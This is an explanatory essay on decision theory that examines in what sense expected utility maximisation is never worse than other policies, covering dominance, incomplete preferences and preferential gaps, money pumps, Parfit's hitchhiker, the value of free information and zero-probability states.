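# Expected utility maximisation as a weakly dominant strategy: when it is never worse, when it only ties, and what this means for agents with preferential gaps

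## What do expected utility, dominance and preferential gaps mean?

In philosophy and economics, expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. An agent that follows it gives each possible result a number for how much it wants that result, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its classic axioms in 1944. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to cases where the agent must supply its own probabilities.

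One argument for the theory is that an agent that maximises expected utility cannot, by its own numbers, expect to do worse than it would by following some other plan, though it may only tie. Some agents have preferences that no single list of numbers can capture, because they neither rank certain pairs of things nor count them as equal. Decision theorists disagree about whether such agents lose anything.

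### States, outcomes and policies

Savage described a decision in three parts. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act, or option, fixes one outcome for each state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and it will either rain or not. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry in both states but has to carry it. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, and stays dry with nothing to carry if it doesn't.

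A lottery assigns probabilities directly to outcomes, without specifying states. A raffle ticket is an example if its buyer knows how many tickets there are.

Many decisions come in sequence. A policy is a complete plan that fixes a choice at every point a decision problem might reach; game theorists call it a strategy. Take Ulysses, whose voyage serves as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). He can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail past the sirens unrestrained and decide later whether to stop at their island. "Sail unrestrained, then go home" is one policy and "sail unrestrained, then stay" is another. Each policy can have its own row in a table, so definitions for single options carry over to whole plans. (Whether Ulysses could stick to the first plan is a separate matter, since he expects the song to change what he wants.)

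A decision rule is a method for picking policies or options across many decision problems, so it is more general than a policy. Two examples are maximising expected utility and maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option $f$ is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(f(s))$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $f(s)$ is the outcome of $f$ in that state, and $u$ is the utility function, which gives every outcome a real number. An expected utility maximiser always takes an option for which this sum is highest. The formula assumes that the choice of option does not change the probabilities of the states.

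The choice that maximises expected utility depends on the distances between the outcomes' utilities as well as their order. Suppose that rain has probability 0.6 and that the walker's utilities are 5 for being dry with an umbrella, 0 for being wet and 10 for being dry without one. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

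Preferences over lotteries fix those distances. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and considers a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Utility in this sense measures preference and need not track money or pleasure. Both generous and selfish agents can have utility functions.

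### Dominance

Dominance compares policies without using probabilities at all. The entries in this table are utilities, and the four policies are the only ones available.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 10 |
| g | 10 | 5 |
| h | 4 | 12 |
| k | 3 | 4 |

One policy strictly dominates another if it gives a better result in every state. For example, f strictly dominates k because it gives 10 rather than 3 in state 1 and 10 rather than 4 in state 2. One policy weakly dominates another if it gives at least as good a result in every state and a better one in at least one. For example, f weakly dominates g because they tie in state 1 and f is better in state 2. Neither f nor h dominates the other, because f is better in state 1 and h is better in state 2.

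A policy is undominated, or admissible, if no other available policy weakly dominates it. Here f and h are both undominated. A policy is weakly dominant if it weakly dominates every other available policy. This is a much stronger property, and no policy in the table has it. Removing h would make f weakly dominant. If we then added a second policy with the same row as f, f would no longer be weakly dominant, because neither of the two is ever better than the other, but both would be undominated.

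If the two states are equally likely, the expected utilities are 10 for f, 7.5 for g, 8 for h and 3.5 for k. If state 1 has a probability of 0.1, the expected utility of h rises to 11.2 and is higher than that of f. The dominance relations are the same in both cases.

Dominance depends on what the agent wants. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, starts with a television game in which two players, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. For Sarah, Steven's choice is the state. If she cares only about her own money, stealing weakly dominates splitting, because it gains her an extra $50,000 if he splits and makes no difference if he steals. But Bonanno warns against assuming that players are selfish and greedy. If Sarah instead likes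 the even split best and, when she gets nothing, would rather Steven had the money, then splitting strictly dominates stealing, even though the dollar amounts are the same.

For dominance to give good advice, the agent's choice must also leave the probabilities of the states unchanged. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give the example of someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases they would rather not sit in an uncomfortable shelter. Ignoring the siren then dominates sheltering, which is absurd because sheltering makes death less likely.

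### The four axioms

The calculations so far took the utilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries and asked when a utility function exists. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
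- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B to the agent.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change the agent's preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. An agent that violates Completeness therefore has no single utility function to maximise. However, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) show in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent many such agents.

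### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can lack a strict preference between two things in two ways. It is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other, and it has a preferential gap if neither is. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but allows indifference.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap with a sweetening test, which checks whether slightly improving one option settles the choice. In his first example, an agent has no strict preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to one pot makes the agent strictly prefer that pot, and removing a dollar makes it strictly prefer the other. Since every such change creates a strict preference, the agent was indifferent between the original pots.

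In his second example, the agent again has no strict preference, this time between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. The agent may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg, even though they prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. In that case, the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. A big enough sweetener might create a strict preference, but a gap requires only that some sweeteners don't.

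No utility function fits the second case. Utilities are real numbers, so the egg's utility must be higher than, lower than or equal to the album's. If it were higher, the agent would prefer the egg, and if it were lower, the agent would prefer the album. If the two were equal, the agent would prefer the egg and a dollar to the album.

According to Thornley, an agent that has to pick between two options may pick arbitrarily without being indifferent between them. Some economists define preference as a disposition to choose, and on that definition Completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead treat preference as a judgment that explains choices. On either definition, the claim that every pick reveals a preference or indifference looks weak once the agent is offered sweetened options, because an agent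 that keeps picking the album about as often after the dollar is added is not behaving as an indifferent agent would.

Put more plainly, even someone who reads preferences off choices can tell a gap from indifference by adding the dollar.

A completion of an agent's preferences is a complete ordering that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills the gaps. The agent with the egg and the album has several possible completions. One puts both versions of the egg above the album, another puts both below it, and a third puts the album between the egg with a dollar and the egg alone. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a rational agent's preferences have some coherent completion, which is weaker than requiring Completeness.

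Doubts about Completeness go back at least to Aumann (1962), who built a utility theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman (2023), *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but Completeness was the one he also found hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

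Bales and colleagues argue from examples. In one, someone can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both, and has no preference between the two. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims, so the person would get it only by saving their father. The counselling is worth having, but it hardly obliges them to save him. The same can happen when the stakes are low. A person torn between a picnic and bowling need not go bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has risen by ten cents.

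Their other argument is that finite minds cannot form and keep consistent preferences over infinitely many outcomes. This seems the weaker of the two, because it explains why an agent might not yet have compared two things, whereas the people in the examples have compared them and still find no ranking. A defender of Completeness can reply that these people are merely unsure of their preferences, but would have to argue for that, since they may not feel that they are missing any fact.

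### Two meanings of "dominated"

The word "dominated" has a second meaning in writing about money pumps. There, a strategy is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another available strategy. A money pump is a series of choices that leads an agent to pursue a dominated strategy. An agent that ends up with the egg alone, when it could have had the egg and a dollar, has pursued a dominated strategy. An agent that ends up with the album has not, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, with or without the dollar.

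Game theorists compare payoffs state by state, as in the table of f, g, h and k. Their definition of weak dominance requires a result at least as good in every state, so a preferential gap in a single state rules it out. The money-pump definition uses only the agent's strict preferences between final results, and applies to agents with no utility function.

The words "strictly" and "weakly" can also mislead. In describing a theorem about policies under uncertainty, Thornley calls a policy "strictly dominated" if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Game theorists would call that policy weakly dominated. In the table, g is "strictly dominated" in Thornley's sense, even though f only ties with it in state 1.

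## In what sense is expected utility maximisation never worse than another policy?

"An expected utility maximiser never does worse" could be a claim about what the agent expects, what it gets in each state, or how its decision rule performs across many problems. The claim about expectations is almost trivially true, and the claim about states is false. Whether the claim about decision rules is true depends on which problems one counts and how one scores the results.

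### In expectation

Suppose an agent can choose from a finite list of policies, and picks a policy $\pi^*$ with the highest expected utility. Then for every policy $\pi$ on the list,

$$EU(\pi^*) \geq EU(\pi).$$

This follows from the meaning of "highest". The sign is ≥ rather than > because another policy may tie.

The same proof works for any rule that maximises something. For example, no policy has a better worst outcome than the one a maximin agent picks. Suppose the choice is between policy f, which gives 10 in both states, and policy h, which gives 4 in state 1 and 12 in state 2. A maximin agent picks f. If state 1 has probability 0.1, an expected utility maximiser picks h, because its expected utility is 11.2 and f's is 10. Each agent's choice is best by its own measure, so the inequality alone gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

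The inequality becomes informative once we have some reason to accept expected utility as the measure. If an agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, its preferences over lotteries follow expected utility. The inequality then means that the agent doesn't prefer any other available policy to the one it picked, a conclusion that depends mostly on the axioms.

Some theorists have tried to defend the measure more directly, by arguing that expected utility maximisers do better in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument lost support as fewer theorists thought of utility as a real quantity such as strength of desire. If utility only represents preferences, it is unclear what an agent with a higher long-run total has more of. Other defenders argue that each axiom is an obvious constraint on preferences, or that the axioms follow from caring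 only about consequences.

The inequality also uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.1, but state 1 actually comes up half the time. The agent keeps picking h and expects 11.2 per round, but it averages 8, while someone who always picks f gets 10. But h is better than f whenever state 1 has a probability below 0.25, so an agent that believes 0.1 when the true probability is 0.2 still picks the better policy.

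### State by state

Policy h gives 4 in state 1, where f gives 10. So the maximiser can do worse than another policy in a particular state, even if its probabilities are right.

Expected utility maximisation can even do worse in nearly every case. An option with a 1% chance of 2,000 units of utility and a 99% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 20. A maximiser takes it over a guaranteed 10 units and ends up with less 99 times out of 100.

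No other decision rule can avoid this, because neither f nor h dominates the other, so either choice can turn out worse. An agent can rule that out only by choosing a policy that is at least as good as every other in every state, and many problems have no such policy. The maximiser has a weaker guarantee. If another policy does better than the maximiser's in a state with positive probability, it must do worse in some other state, because otherwise it would have had the higher expected utility.

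A bad result therefore isn't evidence of bad preferences. In the replies to his post, Thornley discusses an agent that turns down X for a better gamble Y, gets unlucky, and ends up with something worse than X. He calls this unfortunate but doesn't think it gives the agent any reason to revise its preferences.

### Across many decision problems

Comparing decision rules requires choosing a range of problems and a way to score the results. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, score a rule by the average utility its followers would get if they faced a problem repeatedly.

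By this score, no rule does best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical" rule that always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. For any rule, including expected utility maximisation, one can construct a similar problem in which another rule does better.

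Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare rules only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose a game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of one particular agent. That agent always loses, while others may win. This seems unfair to the agent, even though the game responds only to actions.

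### Choosing one step at a time

In ordinary problems, where nothing in the world depends on how the agent decides, an expected utility maximiser can choose one step at a time and still follow the best overall plan, which many other agents cannot do.

Take the walker with the umbrella again, with the original utilities (5 for being dry with it, 10 for being dry without it and 0 for being wet). Suppose the walker can now look at a barometer first, and has these probabilities:

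| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Barometer rises | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The walker updates by conditioning, which means keeping only the row that matches the observation and rescaling it to add up to 1. If the barometer falls, the probability of rain becomes 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of about 1.7, so the walker takes it and gets 5. If the barometer rises, the probability of rain becomes 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, and the walker leaves the umbrella because doing so has an expected utility of 7.5.

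Now compare complete plans, using the probabilities from before the walker looks:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 |
| Always leave it | 4 |
| Take it if the barometer falls, leave it if it rises | 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 |
| Leave it if the barometer falls, take it if it rises | 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 |

The best plan consists of exactly the choices that the walker makes one at a time. This holds in general, because the expected utility of a plan is an average over the possible observations $e$:

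$$EU(\pi) = \sum_e P(e)\, EU(\pi(e) \mid e)$$

Here $\pi(e)$ is what the plan prescribes after $e$. Changing that choice changes only one term of the sum, so making every term as large as possible makes the whole sum as large as possible. (A choice after an observation with probability zero makes no difference to the sum.)

The same reasoning covers earlier choices. Suppose the walker first has to decide whether to look at the barometer. The walker can use backward induction, which means predicting the later choices and taking them into account now. Looking leads to an expected utility of 6 and not looking leads to 5, so the walker should look, even if doing so reduced that 6 by any amount less than 1. This assumes that the walker knows which choices are coming.

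Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise choose differently. The walker doesn't need to be resolute, because once the barometer has fallen, taking the umbrella is best even if the walker has forgotten the plan.

Some agents do face a conflict between plans and later choices. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. This violates Independence. In one of Gustafsson's money pumps, such an agent starts with the toss between B and C and can pay a small sum to lock it in. If it doesn't pay and then wins B, it can swap B for A. It knows that it would swap, so declining to pay amounts to choosing the toss between A and C, and it therefore pays. But it could have had the toss between B and C for free by declining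 to pay and later refusing the swap.

An expected utility maximiser can't have this pair of preferences. Replacing B with A in a fair coin toss changes the expected utility by half the difference between their utilities, so if A is better than B, the toss with A is better too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Hammond proved a more general result in 1988, that agents that don't maximise expected utility are either inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences.

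Choosing one step at a time also requires memory. Suppose a driver is on a road with two identical exits and, at each, can't remember whether she has already passed one. Taking the first exit has utility 0, taking the second has utility 4, and driving past both has utility 1. If she drives on with probability $b$ at each exit, her plan has expected utility $4b(1-b) + b^2$. This is highest at $b = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

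When she reaches an exit, she may want to recalculate. Her plan takes her to the second exit on two thirds of her trips, so she might assign probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. If she uses these weights and assumes that a new $b$ would apply at both exits, the best $b$ is 1/3. A driver who used that value from the start would have an expected utility of only 1. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should recalculate this way, and the simple argument from the umbrella case doesn't settle it.

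### When someone predicts the choice

The barometer moves in the same way whatever the walker would do after seeing it. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, lacks this feature. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars and treat being left in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000.

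Suppose that the driver also misjudges an honest promise 1% of the time. An agent that would pay has an expected utility of

$$0.99 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990.$$

An agent that promises to pay but wouldn't do it has an expected utility of

$$0.99 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01 \times 0 = -990{,}000.$$

So the plan to pay is better by 979,010. But once the agent is in the city, paying costs it $1,000 and gains it nothing more. An agent that chooses afresh at that point will refuse to pay. If it can foresee this while still in the desert, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it there.

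The earlier argument fails because the probability of reaching the city depends on what the agent would do there, so changing one choice changes more than one term of the sum. Refusing increases the utility of arriving by 1,000, but reduces the probability of arriving from 0.99 to 0.01.

Paying is the better plan whenever the driver's accuracy, assumed equal in both directions, is above about 50.03%. At 60% accuracy, for example, the plan to pay has an expected utility of −400,600 and the plan to refuse has −600,000. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an explanatory web page, likewise notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

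The hitchhiker case does not refute expected utility theory as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares compare three theories that all maximise expected utility but use different probabilities. Causal decision theory uses the probabilities of what an action would cause, while evidential decision theory uses the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent takes the action. Under both, the agent refuses to pay once it is in the city. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent pays because it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, including wherever someone else has predicted that output.

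One of their arguments is that a causal or evidential agent would bind itself to pay if it could. They infer that if binding oneself is rational, so is predictably acting as if bound.

Gustafsson's criticism of resolute choice can be used against this last step, although he is writing about money pumps, not the hitchhiker. A reason for adopting a plan may be compelling at the time and have no force later. Without a plan to pay, the hitchhiker would probably have died in the desert, but once in the city, the hitchhiker can keep $1,000 by not paying. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. He also points out that being able to bind oneself adds an option and so changes the decision problem. With that option, even an agent that chooses afresh would do well. It would give up anything less than 979,010 to be bound.

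Yudkowsky and Soares also report the view that problems of this kind unfairly punish rational agents. The view seems less convincing for the hitchhiker than for the alphabetical rule. The driver responds only to whether the agent will pay, and any agent that will pay can expect a lift, however it reached that decision.

Both sides can agree on the numbers and accept that agents who would pay leave the desert more often. They disagree about whether those numbers measure how good a choice made in the city is. Average results seem the more natural score for comparing decision rules across problems, and by that score an agent that maximises expected utility afresh at every point does worse than one that would keep its promise.

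### When there is no best policy

The argument from the definition of a maximum works only if a maximum exists. One always does when there are finitely many policies and states and all utilities are finite. But if an agent can name any whole number and receive that much utility, it would always have done better to name a larger one, so no policy maximises expected utility.

The same thing can happen in a series of trades. Suppose an agent gets an endless sequence of offers, each giving it another dollar. It can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it has to return everything and pay an extra dollar. Accepting one more offer before stopping is always better, but never stopping is worse than refusing the first offer.

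Some critics of money-pump arguments take such cases to show that even agents with impeccable preferences are open to exploitation. Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all pays a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson rejects this conclusion for agents with foresight. If rationality required such an agent to accept every offer, the agent could predict at the first offer that accepting would lose it a dollar. It should then refuse, which contradicts the assumption.

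Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed the opposite in 2004. They held that an agent must accept every offer if it can neither bind itself to a plan nor influence its future choices. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't assume either ability.

His argument doesn't tell the agent where to stop. An agent that plans to stop after a billion offers will want one more dollar when it gets there, since nothing is special about a billion. Gustafsson tentatively suggests taking no money. He also considers stopping at each offer with some tiny probability. This would guarantee that the agent stops eventually, but when the result is to stop, it might be tempted to randomise again.

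Gustafsson does grant that the agent can't avoid forgoing a sure gain. He concludes that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, because otherwise they would condemn clearly rational preferences. But this problem is still an exception to the claim that a maximiser never expects to do worse than it would under another policy, because every policy here has a better alternative.

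Expected utilities can also be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives $2^n$ units of utility if the first heads is on toss $n$. Each possible $n$ adds $(1/2^n) \times 2^n = 1$ to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The Petrograd game gives one unit more for every outcome, so it strictly dominates the St Petersburg game. But its expected utility is also infinite, so an agent that only compares expected utilities has no reason to choose it over the St Petersburg game.

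In the Pasadena game, gains and losses alternate so that the sum depends on the order of the terms, and the game therefore has no expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a partial remedy by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, who takes the difference between two options in each state before averaging. By this method, the Petrograd game is better than the St Petersburg game by exactly 1.

### When calculation has a cost

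In the replies to Thornley's post, Nuño Sempere objected that the usual claim about doing worse is false because it ignores "the cost of doing expected value maximization". When he asks people how much they value different things, they give inconsistent answers, and he finds that getting consistent ones takes a lot of effort. He makes more serious attempts only for large projects and organisations, and takes shortcuts even there.

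Suppose two lunches have utilities 10 and 11, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and finding out would reduce its utility by 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected utility of 10.5, which is better than the 11 − 2 = 9 it would get by working out the answer. Another person in the same discussion said they did roughly this in their twenties, tossing a coin whenever the effort of thinking about a decision would probably outweigh the difference between the likely outcomes.

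A defender of expected utility can count "work it out" and "toss a coin" as two of the available policies. Tossing the coin then has the higher expected utility, so a maximiser tosses it. This is a good reply, but comparing the two policies also takes effort, as does deciding whether to compare them. At some point the agent has to act without a calculation. The argument from the definition of a maximum applies to the policy the agent carries out, however the agent arrived at it. Someone who habitually tosses a coin to choose lunch may be following the policy with the highest expected utility without ever having calculated an expected utility.

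## When is the advantage strict, and when is it only weak?

Judged by its own probabilities and utilities, an expected utility maximiser does strictly better than any policy that falls short of the highest available expected utility. It ties with any policy that reaches that maximum, even one followed only by habit or chance.

Policy f gives 10 in both states, while h has an expected utility of 8 if the states are equally likely. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has an expected utility of 9, so the maximiser does better. But someone who always picks the alphabetically first option picks f, and does as well as the maximiser. If state 1 instead has a probability of 0.25, f and h both have an expected utility of 10, so someone who tosses the coin also does as well as the maximiser.

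Even the slightest change in the probabilities breaks that last tie. Other ties are harder to break because the policies lead to the same results in every case to which the agent assigns nonzero probability.

### Free information

Looking before choosing is sometimes strictly better than not looking, and sometimes only as good. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967) with separate proofs that free information never has negative expected utility for an agent that updates by conditioning. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also proved the result before Savage and Good, in a note published only in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

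Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent has two options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 6 | 6 |

Without further information, a has an expected utility of 5 and b has 6, so the agent takes b. Now suppose a free signal reveals the state. The agent takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, which raises its expected utility by 2, to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

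If a gives 7 rather than 0 in state 2, it is better than b in both states. The agent then takes a whatever the signal shows, so the signal has no value and the agent's expected utility is 8.5 with or without it.

In general, if $e$ ranges over the possible results of looking and $x$ over the options, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_x EU(x \mid e) \;\geq\; \max_x \sum_e P(e)\, EU(x \mid e).$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without looking. An agent that looks can still take the option it would have taken anyway, so looking can't lower the maximum expected utility. The two sides are equal exactly when the same option is best or tied for best after every result that has positive probability.

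Information can therefore change an agent's beliefs and still have no value. With the original a and b, if the signal is right with probability $q \geq 0.5$ and points to state 1, a has an expected utility of $10q$ and b still has 6. At 55% accuracy, the agent becomes more confident of state 1 but keeps taking b. At 60%, a and b tie after this signal, so the agent might switch but gains nothing by it. The signal has a positive value only above 60%, where it is worth $5q - 3$. At 80% accuracy, this is 1.

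If $p$ is the probability of state 1, the agent's highest expected utility is the larger of $10p$ and 6, so its graph is flat up to $p = 0.6$ and then rises. A signal moves $p$ from 0.5 to a higher or lower value, and the possible values average 0.5. Because the graph never bends downwards, its average height at those values can't be below its height at 0.5. The average is strictly higher only if the signal can raise $p$ above 0.6.

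Good's proof needs some assumptions besides conditioning. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post that examines them, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Looking must not itself make the agent worse off, and it must not change the states on which the options depend. For example, a cook who opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen may make it fall. The evidence need not be certain, however. Graves extends the result to agents that update on uncertain evidence by Richard Jeffrey's rule, such as a walker who glimpses the barometer in bad light and becomes more confident, but not certain, that it has fallen.

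The result doesn't carry over to every agent that lacks precise beliefs or desires. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it fails under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. They add that their analysis depends on how an agent should handle a sequence of choices, which is controversial.

### States with probability zero

A maximiser can choose a weakly dominated option if the states in which that option does worse have probability zero. Suppose policy f gives 10 in both states, while policy g gives 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, so f weakly dominates g. If state 2 has probability zero, both policies have an expected utility of 10, and a maximiser may choose g. If state 2 has a probability of 0.01, the expected utility of f is still 10, but that of g is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95, so the maximiser must choose f.

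An expected utility maximiser can choose a weakly dominated option only when it ties with another option for the highest expected utility. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove in *Dominance and Optimality* that an option is not weakly dominated if it is the only best option under some belief. If f is at least as good as g in every state, f has at least as high an expected utility under any probabilities, so g is never the only best option. With finitely many states, a maximiser never chooses a strictly dominated option, because the dominating option is better in every state and at least one state has positive probability.

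The usual fix is to give every state a positive probability. Cheng and Börgers prove that an option that is optimal under such a belief is never weakly dominated, and they note that game theorists have interpreted such beliefs as a sign of caution. Any positive probability is enough. If state 2 has probability $\varepsilon$, the expected utility of f exceeds that of g by $5\varepsilon$.

But a probability small enough to serve only as a tie-breaker can also reverse the ranking of options that weren't tied. Suppose another option, m, gives 11 in state 1 and −1,000,000 in state 2. If state 2 has probability zero, m beats f by 1. If state 2 has a probability of one in 100,000, the expected utility of m drops to about 1, well below that of f. An agent that adopts the repair must therefore assign a probability to every remote possibility, and it may have little evidence to base those probabilities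 on.

Plans have the same weakness, since a choice at a point that the agent considers impossible to reach does not affect expected utility. In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2026) handles such cases differently by letting an agent treat some events as "implausible", which means that they have zero prior probability but can still influence earlier choices in some circumstances. He argues that this is the smallest departure from expected utility maximisation that lets an observer identify what the agent would believe after such an event.

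### Caution about other players

Giving everything positive probability raises a further problem in games, because players may have good reason to rule out some choices. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019) illustrate this in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity* with a game that Larry Samuelson introduced in 1992. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
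|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

For Bob, L weakly dominates R. The two tie if Ann plays T, and L is better if she plays D. If Bob is cautious and gives D some probability, he plays L. Ann can work this out, so she should be certain that he will not play R. But if she is cautious too, she must give R some probability, and no single belief can meet both requirements.

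Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin answer this by giving Ann a set of beliefs and calling a strategy rational only if it is a best reply to every belief in the set. Suppose one belief assigns L probability 1 and another assigns it 0.9. T is best under both, since its expected payoff is 1 rather than 0 under the first and 0.9 rather than 0.1 under the second. The first belief reflects Ann's reasoning about Bob, and the second makes her cautious. They prove that when players are rational and cautious, and reason in this way about each other at every level, they play exactly the strategies that survive repeated elimination of weakly dominated ones.

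This approach gives up Completeness. If Ann's set also contained a belief that gave L a probability of only 0.4, D would be the best reply to that belief and T the best reply to the others, so no strategy would be rational for her. An older approach gives up Continuity instead. It uses a lexicographic probability system, an ordered list of beliefs in which later beliefs matter only when options tie under all the earlier ones. Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and H. Jerome Keisler found in 2008 that, under standard technical conditions, this older approach can't in general support unlimited reasoning of this kind about other players' rationality.

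A single belief that gives L a probability of 0.9 is enough for Ann to choose T. The more complicated models are needed to explain how she can avoid weakly dominated strategies while being certain that Bob avoids them too. Both models drop an axiom of expected utility theory to do this.

### Infinitely many states

When there are infinitely many states, it may be impossible to give each one positive probability. At most ten states can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. The states with positive probability can therefore be put in a numbered list. There are too many points where a dart could land on a line to list this way, so some of them must have probability zero.

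Even when the states can be listed, an agent might think them all equally likely. Suppose someone draws a number from 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no number favoured. If each number had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each number must have probability zero, although the probability that some number comes up is 1.

Standard probability theory rules out this draw by requiring countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Here, the zero probabilities would have to add up to 1. Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many events at a time, so it allows the draw.

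Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, builds such a probability by starting with a uniform draw from the numbers 1 to $n$ and letting $n$ grow. The even numbers get probability 1/2, the multiples of seven get 1/7, and the powers of two get zero. For some sets, the proportion does not converge, but a theorem guarantees that one can consistently assign a value to each of them.

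Now consider two acts. The first gives a utility of $1/n$ if number $n$ comes up, and the second gives zero whatever happens. The first is better in every state, so it strictly dominates the second. But the numbers up to 1,000 together have probability zero, and for every larger number the first act gives less than 1/1,000, so its expected utility is at most 1/1,000. The same argument works for a million or any other number, so its expected utility is exactly zero. The two acts therefore tie in expected utility, and a maximiser may choose the second even though it is strictly dominated.

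Stinchcombe remarks that this is "not very much dominance". For any fixed amount, however small, the better act's advantage is smaller than that amount with probability 1. If the better act gave an extra 0.01 in every state, its expected utility would be 0.01 higher and there would be no tie.

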